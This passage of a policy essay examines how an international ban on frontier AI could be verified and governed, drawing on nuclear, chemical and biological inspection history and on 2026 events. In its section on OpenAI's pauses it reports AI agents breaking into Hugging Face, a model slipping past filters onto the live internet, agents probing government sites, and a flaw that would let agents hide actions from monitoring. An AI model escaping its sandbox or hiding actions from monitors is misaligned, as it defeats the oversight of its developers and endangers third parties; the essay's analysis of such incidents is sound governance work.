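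Western governments learned the programme's true scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. In January 1991, American and British experts visited four of the sites and learned more in a few days than they had from 15 years of diplomacy. Their hosts misled them and tried to keep them away from some of the equipment, but they saw enough, including a chamber for explosive tests, to be confident that the work was for weapons.

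Negotiators spent the late 1990s drafting a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the plan in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors wouldn't catch cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The first objection is serious, because the same tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and its owner can clean it before inspectors arrive. The convention still has no inspectors. Its support office has about four staff, and members pay roughly $2 million a year to run the whole convention.

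### Matching the record to an AI ban

The jobs in an AI ban resemble different parts of this history.

| Past job | Nearest job in an AI ban | How the past job went |
|---|---|---|
| Checking declared uranium and plutonium | Counting chips in declared data centres | Well, while inspectors had access |
| Watching countries destroy chemical weapons | Watching owners destroy surplus chips | Well, but slowly |
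| Visiting nearly 5,000 chemical plants | Visiting universities and small firms that own more than 16 H100s | Thin coverage |
| Finding secret sites in Iraq and Syria | Finding hidden clusters | Badly, until a government lost a war |
| Policing biological research | Policing AI research | Nobody inspected it |

Chips are in some ways easier to check than uranium. They are discrete objects that a manufacturer can number, and nobody can make advanced ones in a hidden workshop. An inspector with a list could probably count the chips in a large data centre more exactly than the IAEA can measure the plutonium in a large reprocessing plant, where a 1% measurement error can conceal the loss of enough plutonium for several bombs a year.

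But counting the chips doesn't reveal what their owner is doing with them. The IAEA schedules inspections according to how long it would take to turn nuclear material into a bomb, and for the most sensitive material it aims to detect a diversion within about a month. At 40% of full capacity, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI agreement's ceiling, in about seven hours. An owner who secretly used only 1% of the chips could do it in about a month. Monthly visits would therefore be too infrequent, and inspectors would need equipment that monitored the chips continuously and that the owner couldn't tamper with. The IAEA's long experience with cameras and seals would help, but a camera can't show which computation a chip is running.

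Policing research is much harder, because a new training method is not a physical object and needs no special building. A small experiment, like a fermentation tank, could serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose. The Soviet case suggests that insiders are the best source of information, so the whistleblower protections in the MIRI agreement may be more useful than its laboratory audits.

### How long a cheat would need to hide

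Inspectors only have to find a hidden cluster before it produces something dangerous. Suppose a government hides a cluster of 5,000 H100s, half the size that MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably spot, and runs it at 40% of capacity. It would pass the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days, but if a dangerous model needed 10²⁶ FLOP, the cluster would have to run for about 19 months.

That gives inspectors some time, but Iraq hid its bomb programme for about ten years, Syria kept weapons back for more than twelve, and the Soviet Union concealed most of its germ programme for about fifteen. An AI project that stayed hidden for even two years, about a fifth as long as Iraq's, would finish the training run with months to spare. Better algorithms would also shorten the run.

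The comparison somewhat understates AI inspectors' chances. Iraq hid its programme before the reforms of the 1990s, and the Soviet Union faced no inspectors. A hidden cluster would also need thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers, all of which would keep records. The inspectors' chances would therefore depend heavily on whether those records were complete from the start, including records of chips sold before the ban. Syria's false declaration in 2013 took more than a decade to correct. If a country under-reported its chips by 5,000 in the first year of a ban, inspectors might still be trying to correct the error long after the country had used the chips for banned AI work.

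The record of inspectorates so far therefore justifies trusting a well-funded body to monitor declared data centres, but not much confidence that it would catch a determined government cheating in time. This record should encourage supporters of a ban who can accept some cheating because they mainly want to slow AI down. MIRI can't accept even one successful cheat, so it would need an inspectorate with a much better record than any has yet achieved.

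### Hiring people who understand AI

No government has many AI experts. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and is one of the largest public bodies of its kind, had a little over 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies had nearly 50 times as many technical researchers, most of whom could earn far more at these companies than in public service.

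A ban would make recruitment easier, because it would put many AI researchers out of work. The teams that took apart Iraq's nuclear programme set a good precedent. They borrowed experts from the weapons laboratories of nuclear powers, since people who have built bombs know what a bomb programme looks like. A few hundred former AI researchers would make a stronger inspectorate than any government could assemble today.

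Keeping inspectors competent would be harder. The OPCW worries about losing the knowledge its work depends on now that the declared chemical weapons stockpiles are gone. The *Medium-Term Plan of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 2025–2028* (2025) calls for preserving skills in detecting, analysing and destroying chemical agents, and proposes rehiring former staff for special missions. The OPCW's seven-year limit for most staff makes these skills harder to keep. AI inspectors would have a similar problem, because after a decade without legal frontier research, only people who had broken the ban would have recent experience of training a frontier model.

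### Keeping the rules up to date

The chemical weapons treaty deals with new inventions partly through a broad definition. In February 2026, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died with epibatidine, a poison first found in a South American frog, in his body. Epibatidine isn't on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. Arias replied that this didn't matter, because the treaty covers any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people.

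An AI treaty could likewise ban any attempt to build superintelligence, whatever method the developer used. That would help a court judge a laboratory afterwards, but an inspector in a data centre would still need a numerical limit to check, just as OPCW inspectors rely on lists to decide which plants to visit. The OPCW also expects the chemical industry to keep growing and changing its methods, so inspectors will have to learn about a wider range of processes.

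The nuclear industry changes slowly compared with AI. The IAEA needed six years to turn the lessons of Iraq into the Additional Protocol, and states could still refuse to sign. An AI body would have to change its technical rules within weeks, so its competence would depend largely on the judgement of the few people with the power to change them.

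## Whether those in charge would use a ban for their own ends

The few people with the power to change a ban's rules might understand AI very well and still gain from changing them badly. The leading states, their security agencies, AI companies or the ban's own officials could capture the ban for their own benefit. The evidence is clearest for security agencies, because American intelligence officers used UN weapons inspections in the 1990s to spy on the Iraqi army.

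### A leading state that wants to keep its lead

A country that leads in AI has a reason to support a ban, because a ban could preserve its lead. The MIRI agreement would limit the computation used in new training runs, but this limit would not apply to the use of older models. A Brazilian company that started after the ban would be limited to less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4, an American model from 2023, while American companies could keep selling their older models.

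Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan. The United States could no longer pull further ahead of China, but both countries would keep their lead over everyone else, and the ceiling would make that lead very hard to close.

A leading state could exploit the power to set ceilings and grant exceptions. It might lower the ceiling just after its own companies had finished a large training run, or approve a project labelled medical at home but refuse a similar one abroad. Outsiders could look for signs of this in the timing of rule changes and the record of approvals. If American and Chinese companies waited 20 days for permission and Indian companies with similar plans waited 60, the inspectors would need to explain the difference.

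Motives are harder to establish. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear energy under the Baruch Plan. It offered to destroy its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and regarded the plan as a way to prolong the American monopoly. The American position did prolong the monopoly, but disarming before inspections began would have meant relying on Soviet promises, so a government could have insisted on this order out of either caution or self-interest.

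### Security agencies that want an exemption

Armies and intelligence services would want to keep developing AI, if only because they would suspect their foreign counterparts of doing so. They could exploit official secrecy, which lets a government refuse an inspection without showing that it has a good reason.

Governments have often written exemptions for themselves into law. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and a year later Congress allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The Senate had also insisted that no sample taken by inspectors could leave the country for analysis. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

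Under an AI ban, a register of chips would give outsiders the best warning that a government was using the ban for its own ends. If the share of a country's chips in restricted military sites rose from 2% to 10%, other governments would have reason to worry even if they never saw inside those sites. They could also watch for AI researchers who took defence jobs and stopped publishing.

### How American intelligence used the inspections in Iraq

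Security agencies can also exploit the inspections themselves. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It borrowed many of its experts and much of its equipment from governments.

UNSCOM's camera network grew to cover more than 300 Iraqi sites. For the first three years, inspectors collected the tapes in person, but from March 1996 radio relays sent the pictures straight to Baghdad. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that the Americans who built and maintained these relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in them to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The messages had little to do with banned weapons, but they were very useful to American military planners.

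The CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman about the operation, according to Gellman's sources, but the US government kept it from the two men who led UNSCOM in those years, Rolf Ekeus of Sweden and then Richard Butler of Australia. One official said Washington didn't want its access to depend on a multinational body that might change how it operated. Officials had considered the danger that the operation would discredit arms inspections, but judged that it was unlikely to be discovered.

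Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials, and the US government would neither confirm nor deny the story. Ekeus said at the time that he couldn't believe it, since Iraqi agents were always taking the relays apart. But Musings on Iraq (2018), a history blog, reports that he later told Swedish Radio that the United States had manipulated the inspections. He said it had tried to find Saddam Hussein and to create crises that would justify an attack.

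UNSCOM's leaders did know about a separate eavesdropping operation meant to catch Iraqis hiding weapons. The former inspector Scott Ritter said in a press report reproduced by the Global Policy Forum that the UN ran it until March 1998, when the United States took over with Butler's approval. According to the Arms Control Association, the Americans gave UNSCOM the intercepts that concerned its work and kept the rest.

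Ritter told Vest and Madsen (1999) that after the takeover, only foreigners with American security clearances could take part. The United States shares such clearances with the eavesdropping agencies of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A team could therefore be nominally international while all its members came from one alliance.

The revelations were at most one cause of UNSCOM's collapse. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, and it shut them out after American and British air strikes in December 1998, before the main stories appeared. Diplomats quoted in IPS's *No Signs of Thaw on Iraq* (1999) expected the accusations to make little difference to the deadlock at the UN. The Arms Control Association's *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* links the commission's end to Iraq's refusal to cooperate and to a widening split in the Security Council.

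But Iraq had always said that the inspectors were spies, and now its claim was partly true. This made UNSCOM much harder to defend against Russia, which wanted to abolish it. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a UN panel advised using the UN's own employees as inspectors wherever possible. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new body that followed this advice. Inspectors didn't return to Iraq until November 2002, and in the four years without them, American and British intelligence services came to believe that Iraq possessed weapons it no longer had.

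The inspectors in the MIRI agreement would work openly for Washington or Beijing, so neither government could be fooled about whom they served, as Ekeus and Butler apparently were. Scher and colleagues also promise that the agreement won't hamper the spying both countries already do. But an American inside a Chinese data centre could learn about far more than AI training, and the CIA would surely ask what they had seen. China might then restrict inspectors' access, and it would have a better excuse for doing so than Iraq had.

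### AI companies and the "bootleggers and Baptists"

The best-known account of how companies profit from well-meant rules is *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. Yandle's example is laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. Politicians can then please a group that gives them money while appearing to serve the public.

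The two groups can be sincere, and they needn't conspire. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, notes that companies may share the campaigners' concerns, but that the resulting rules still tend to cost small firms proportionately more. In an article for Reason, Yandle applied his theory to a call for AI licensing by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and compared the idea to Queen Elizabeth I's attempt to control printing by giving the rights to a member of the printers' guild.

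Under a ban, the bootleggers would be the companies that already owned the best models. They could keep selling those models without paying to develop new ones or fearing that a newcomer would overtake them. They would have good reason to lobby for exceptions, and for a starting date that let a model still in training count as an existing one. A telling sign of this self-interest would be a company praising the ban in public while asking for an exception that only it could meet.

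This worries some people who aren't economists. Henri Mattila interviewed David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who campaigns for international limits on AI. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* (2026), Mattila objects that heavy regulation lets the best-connected firms gather power. Krueger has suggested that the most robust way to stop the race is to stop making advanced AI chips. That would leave companies fewer licences to lobby for, though it would make the chips they already own more valuable.

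Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), called his own theory "crude". Its main weakness is that almost any position a company takes can be made to look selfish, so the theory needs testing on cases where it makes a definite prediction.

### Anthropic's confidential bill

One such case arose in October 2026, when Politico published a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would regulate AI rather than ban it, but it shows what a company known for supporting regulation asks legislators for in private. If Yandle's theory fits, the draft should burden Anthropic's smaller rivals and have the support of safety campaigners.

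*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need a federal court order. The draft would override some state laws on AI safety. AI companies could pay the outside evaluators of their models, provided the fee didn't depend on the result.

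The draft doesn't fit the theory well. It was based on Anthropic's published proposals, which would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Those limits would cover Anthropic and its biggest competitors but not small ones.

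The campaigners were furious, too. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and would need no licence. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, objects that a judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer and users, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving it available.

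Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself from an unpredictable government. Anthropic had reason to be nervous. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes how the Trump administration had used threats of export controls and licensing demands in its dealings with AI companies.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's answer, which came from Anthony Cimino, the head of its federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft put ideas that Anthropic had advocated for months into legal language, for a few congressional offices that had asked to see it. He defended a meaningful test in court because officials could abuse the power to halt a model, but agreed that the test shouldn't be so hard to meet that officials never use the power. The damage thresholds came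 from California law, and he thought it was probably time to reconsider them. He also promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

That part had been the most awkward for Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (June 2026) reports that the company asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. Mowshowitz argues that the draft falls well short of that. He also thinks officials must be able to block a dangerous model before arguing the case in court, because some mistakes with AI can't be undone.

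Anthropic's wider record is mixed. It backed an AI safety bill in Massachusetts that OpenAI objected to, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The leaked draft is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would use a ban to shut out small rivals, but better evidence that even a company that campaigns for regulation may try to limit the power to stop its own models. Under a ban, outsiders should look especially closely at what companies propose about the burden of proof and who pays the inspectors.

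### Officials whose jobs depend on the ban

Yandle's article also discusses regulators, who he had assumed wanted to keep costs down for society but kept blundering. He came to think that they were avoiding trouble for themselves, such as blame for a mistake or a legislator's anger. An inspector would be ruined for approving a dangerous training run, but would hear complaints only from the applicant after refusing a harmless one. Inspectors would therefore tend to refuse too much and to prefer broad, simple prohibitions.

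Officials could exploit their power to define restricted research. Signs of this would include a list of banned topics that kept growing without published reasons, or inspectors who left for well-paid jobs at companies they had licensed. Yandle also cites a finding that the FTC was less likely to act against companies based in the districts of the congressmen who oversaw it. The MIRI agreement's technical body would answer to the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies.

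There is less evidence that officials can keep a body open once governments want to close it. UNSCOM's successor stayed open until June 2007, four years after the invasion of Iraq, costing about $10 million a year. But it stayed open because governments disagreed about how to end its work, and Russia wanted a formal finding on Iraq's weapons first. That fits Lall's view that member governments do more harm to international bodies than self-interested staff do.

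### The removal of José Bustani

In March 2002 the United States asked the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to call for the resignation of the organisation's head, José Bustani, whom it accused of poor financial management and of damaging staff morale. Members had renewed his term without opposition less than two years earlier. The council voted 17 to 5 in favour, with 18 abstentions, short of the two-thirds needed. The United States then had a special session of all the members called, and they dismissed him on 22 April.

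Bustani appealed to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* found that members had dismissed him at the "insistent request" of the United States and had given extremely vague reasons. The judges held that a fixed term helps protect an organisation's head from political pressure, so members can't end it whenever they like. Early dismissal might be lawful for grave misconduct, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body.

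Bustani also claimed that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The judges didn't rule on this claim because they had already found enough to decide the case. They also didn't decide whether the American complaints about his management were justified.

The ruling came in July 2003, 15 months after the dismissal. By then someone else was running the OPCW and the invasion of Iraq was over. Bustani hadn't asked for his job back. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he had promised to give to an OPCW programme for developing countries. The OPCW had to pay him €50,000 in moral damages and his lost salary up to May 2005, and the United States suffered no penalty.

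### Protected terms of office

The MIRI agreement would make a dismissal like Bustani's legal. The draft doesn't require misconduct or a hearing before the Council recalls a Director-General, so the two governments together could remove someone who had exposed a deal between them. A director who hoped for a second term would also have reason to please both governments.

A better rule would be a single term of perhaps seven years, with removal only for misconduct or incapacity found by independent judges. Removing a bad director would take longer under this rule. A director who kept using the thirty-day emergency power foolishly might do a lot of damage while the judges prepared a hearing, so the judges would need authority to suspend the director within days.

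### Independent funding

Under the MIRI agreement, either government could leave the technical body short of money by withholding its share of the budget, even if the body's director is protected. A compulsory levy on data centres would help, as would a reserve large enough to cover a year's work.

Neither would slow inspections or expose secrets. But governments would lose control, because a body with its own income is harder to discipline or close. The result would be more protection from the leading states and less from self-interested officials, which seems a good trade because governments have been the problem much more often.

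### Inspectors from rival states

A Russian technician working on UNSCOM's relays might well have found the hidden antennas. The MIRI agreement's two-signature rule relies on this kind of rivalry between governments, and it should work well when the training run is in the United States or China. It offers much less protection to a laboratory in Brazil, because both inspectors' governments may want Brazil to stay behind in AI.

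A third inspector, drawn by lot from the other members, would help, but one more government would see the laboratory's code and more runs would be delayed. If each inspector independently objected to 10% of runs, two inspectors would hold up 19% of them and three would hold up 27%. The United States and China would probably refuse to give the third inspector a veto anyway. An inspector who could only publish a dissent would cause no delay and might still embarrass the other two.

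### Limits on what leaves the site

A host will admit inspectors more readily if they can't take its secrets home. MIRI's rule against carrying data away helps, but UNSCOM's relays show that the monitoring equipment itself can leak secrets. The host needs the right to examine every device and to limit how much data it transmits.

A limit of this kind would protect finished models very well. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 8 trillion bits, and a device limited to 1,000 bits a second would need about 250 years to transmit it. But the same device could send a 2,000-word description of a new training method in under two minutes. To protect secrets like that, the device would have to send only a verdict, such as whether a run stayed below the ceiling.

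Reporting only verdicts would make disputes slower to resolve. If three days of logs were missing, experts elsewhere couldn't study the remaining logs and would have to travel to the site. Limits at the site would also achieve little unless the technical body were required to report less to Washington and Beijing.

### Outside audit

Some of UNSCOM's technical staff noticed strange radio bursts when American spy planes flew over, but couldn't trace them. An auditor with the right to open any piece of equipment might have found the source. Auditors could also compare how long companies from different countries waited for approval and check the reasons for each refusal. The MIRI agreement wouldn't require inspectors to give those reasons.

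Auditing would make secrets harder to keep, because more people would see confidential designs and learn how the monitoring devices work, and that knowledge would help anyone trying to defeat the devices. Publishing the results a year late would reduce the risk. Audits needn't delay approvals if they take place afterwards. The auditors would have to be independent of both governments and companies, and the complaints about Anthropic's draft suggest that they shouldn't be paid by the people they audit.

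### No military exemption

Applying the same inspections to military sites would close the largest gap, but it would also reveal the most secrets. Foreign inspectors might learn what an army's computers are for and where it keeps them, so the United States and China might both refuse.

If they did refuse, negotiators could limit the number of chips behind restricted access. Suppose each country could keep 1,000 H100s there. Running at 40% of capacity, those chips would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors would only have to count chips at the gate and check that the rest were in ordinary monitored buildings. Better algorithms would let the same chips produce an equally capable model in less time, so the allowance would have to shrink over time, and each army would have to hand over chips it had already built its systems around.

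## Whether improvised halts are worse than standing institutions

Protected terms, levies and outside auditors require an institution. Until one exists, only improvised action, such as by an AI company or an intelligence agency, could stop a dangerous model. Americans improvised several restraints on AI in 2026. Biologists and diplomats tried similar measures decades earlier, and the results of those are clearer.

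### Speed, knowledge and willing partners

An ad hoc actor can be much faster than a treaty. The MIRI agreement's complaint procedure gives an accused government about six days before it must open a suspected site. In that time, a data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of capacity could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the agreement's ceiling. The company that owns the chips could react in about an hour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm.

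The engineers who trained a model also know where its copies are and how to switch them off, while a foreign inspector would have to ask. A few willing countries can also agree on strict rules without weakening them to win over an unwilling one.

Governments increasingly work this way. *Organization without delegation* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2013) studies informal intergovernmental bodies, which have no formal treaty or no permanent secretariat, such as the G7 and the G20. *The Supply of Informal International Governance* (Manulak and Snidal) reports that the number of informal bodies has grown from 27 to more than 140 since 1990, while the number of formal ones has grown only from 320 to 340. Members of an informal body can make decisions together without creating legal obligations or handing authority to officials, which Abbott and Biersteker (2024) call "soft pooling". This suits governments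 that distrust each other too much to set up an agency.

### Mistakes with nobody to correct them

Opinions of such bodies vary a lot. Vabulas and Snidal (2011) collected descriptions of the G8 that range from a "global hot-tub party" to a "modern democratic concert of leaders".

Suppose five governments that control the supply of AI chips informally agree to cut off a Malaysian company that they suspect of training a forbidden model. They have confused it with another company with a similar name. The Malaysian company has no office to complain to and no published rule to cite. If it sues in one of the five countries, the judge will find no record of the decision, and each government can say that the others supplied the evidence. Malaysia never gave the five governments any authority over its companies, so its government may ignore their decision.

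The five would also have chosen the training limit, the exceptions and the starting date, and countries that joined later would mostly have to accept them. *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts* (2020) describes established powers using informal bodies to preserve their privileges while they adapt to the rise of others. A treaty conference can also produce unequal terms, as the NPT shows, but the countries that lose out can at least take part in the negotiations and refuse to sign.

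### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into another. Some feared they might accidentally create a bacterium that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The US National Academy of Sciences had asked Berg to form the group, but neither he nor the academy could order anyone to stop. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

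About 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments and still barred the most dangerous ones. The halt had lasted seven months, and scientists who wanted to do the research had decided when to end it. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on the Asilomar rules, and it could withdraw grants from laboratories that broke them. It relaxed the guidelines over the following years as experience showed the early fears were exaggerated.

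The halt went about as well as an improvised one could, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Few laboratories had the skill to do the experiments, hardly anyone had a product to sell, and one public body paid for much of the work. A seven-month delay did most of the laboratories little harm. A leading AI company, by contrast, has investors, customers and competitors to think about, and pays for its own research.

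Berg's group also left most of the public out, and the Asilomar organisers kept germ warfare and ethics off the agenda. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city council stopped those experiments locally until a panel of residents had studied the question. The scientists had to argue their case again to people who had played no part in the first decision. The panel eventually let the work go ahead under slightly stricter rules.

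### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002, Spanish forces boarded a ship in the Arabian Sea and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles hidden under sacks of cement. The United States let the ship go because Yemen had bought the missiles and no law allowed anyone to seize them. The following May, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), in which countries would help each other stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. Eleven governments agreed on its principles in just over three months, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention had taken 17 years.

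The initiative has no treaty, secretariat or budget. E-International Relations gives it as an example of states creating an informal body when they could have used an existing organisation or treaty. More than 100 countries have endorsed it, but China and India haven't, and China has questioned whether its methods are legal.

The Proliferation Security Initiative's best-known success came in October 2003, when German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear programme two months later. American officials credited the initiative, though some people involved said the operation would have happened without it. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because the members publish no full list of what they have stopped.

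The initiative also created no new legal powers. Members promise to use the powers they already have, so if the same missiles sailed to Yemen under the flag of an unwilling country, a navy might still have to let them go. Similarly, a group of chip-making countries could lawfully refuse to sell chips to a suspect laboratory, but they couldn't enter its building.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached Critical, the highest level of cyberattack risk in the company's own rules. On 18 August, it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a type of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

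OpenAI acted on its own authority. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Fortune (2026) noted that the framework is voluntary, although European law requires leading AI companies to have some policy of this kind.

In the framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards. In August it let some training of Astra continue under tighter security. It may have specified the safeguards by then and so kept its promise, but no outside body had the authority to say whether it had.

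The second pause followed an accident on 20 September. A model that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later extended the halt to all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to their use of software tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

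OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It had first had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and repaired the new flaws they found. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that a separate review by METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but the two groups hadn't checked the fixes.

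OpenAI seems to have taken both pauses seriously, since they delayed its most valuable work and the tests found real flaws. But it chose what to stop, when to stop and when to restart. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board's safety committee in September, thinks the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he asks the world to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The September pause would do poorly by that standard, since outsiders mostly had to take OpenAI's word that the repairs worked.

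No rival had to follow OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic supported this argument with a 186-page risk report.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The US government can stop a company in ways the company can't easily refuse. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it was so good at cyberattacks, and later offered the public a weaker version, Fable 5. The Trump administration then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, according to Miotti, and Anthropic had to disable them, presumably because it couldn't reliably check every user's nationality.

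Miotti is an advocate, but his account fits Axios's reporting on the administration's threats of export controls. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Congress has exempted most decisions under that law from the usual court review, so a company can ask officials for a licence but has little chance of getting a judge to overrule them.

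The restriction didn't keep Anthropic's later models off the market. By November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was publishing scores for a successor, Claude Fable 5.2.

Export controls are legally strong but poorly suited to stopping AI, because Congress designed them to keep technology from foreigners. An official could use them to keep a model from a hospital in Canada, but they would be an odd legal basis for stopping an American company from training a more dangerous model at home.

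### The National Security Agency's request

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Over the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The New York Times reported that the NSA had approached OpenAI and Anthropic, and wanted only a small team that coordinated closely with the agency to continue the research (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

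It's unclear whether a pause took place. VandeHei couldn't establish that every company complied. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had restricted access to their findings and consulted the government about what to disclose. They announced no pause and argued against slowing legitimate research. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December.

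Secrecy made sense here, because a public request would have told other countries where to look, but it also meant that almost nobody outside could object. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He approves of it as smart and proactive. He may be right about the NSA's expertise, since few other public bodies could test such models. But if officials block a harmless model in secret, only they and the company will know, and the company has reasons to stay on good terms with them.

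### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

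The plaintiffs are improvising, because the legislators who wrote those laws weren't thinking about superintelligence. But the court is a standing institution, where the companies can answer every claim in public, a judge must give reasons, and the losing side can appeal. These steps take time, and the suit hadn't stopped any training by early December. OpenAI's entire September pause was shorter than the time the companies would normally get to file their first reply.

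| Restraint | Who acted, and on what authority | Who could object | How long it lasted | Who judged it finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI, under its own policy | Its staff and directors | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI, under its own policy | Its staff and directors | At most 11 days | OpenAI |
| Export controls | US government, under export law | Anthropic, with little help from courts | In force by June; a successor model was public by November | US government |
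| Reported NSA request | US officials, with no public order | The companies, in private | Unclear, and the NSA disputes the reports | Nobody in public |
| November lawsuit | Non-profit groups, under Californian law | The companies, in court and on appeal | No halt so far | A judge, if one orders a halt |

### What this says about a global ban

OpenAI's two pauses show that a company can stop its most advanced work within days, without a treaty and even at some disadvantage to itself. Some people had doubted that any leading company would do this. The pauses are much weaker evidence about a long halt. Together they lasted at most 25 days, about a seventh of the six-month lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimated, and a company willing to pause that long might still refuse to pause for 250 days.

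All the American measures also left Chinese companies alone. None of them required a government to accept limits on its own projects, let foreign inspectors in or trust a rival to stop. When reporters asked Trump in September about a slowdown, he said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

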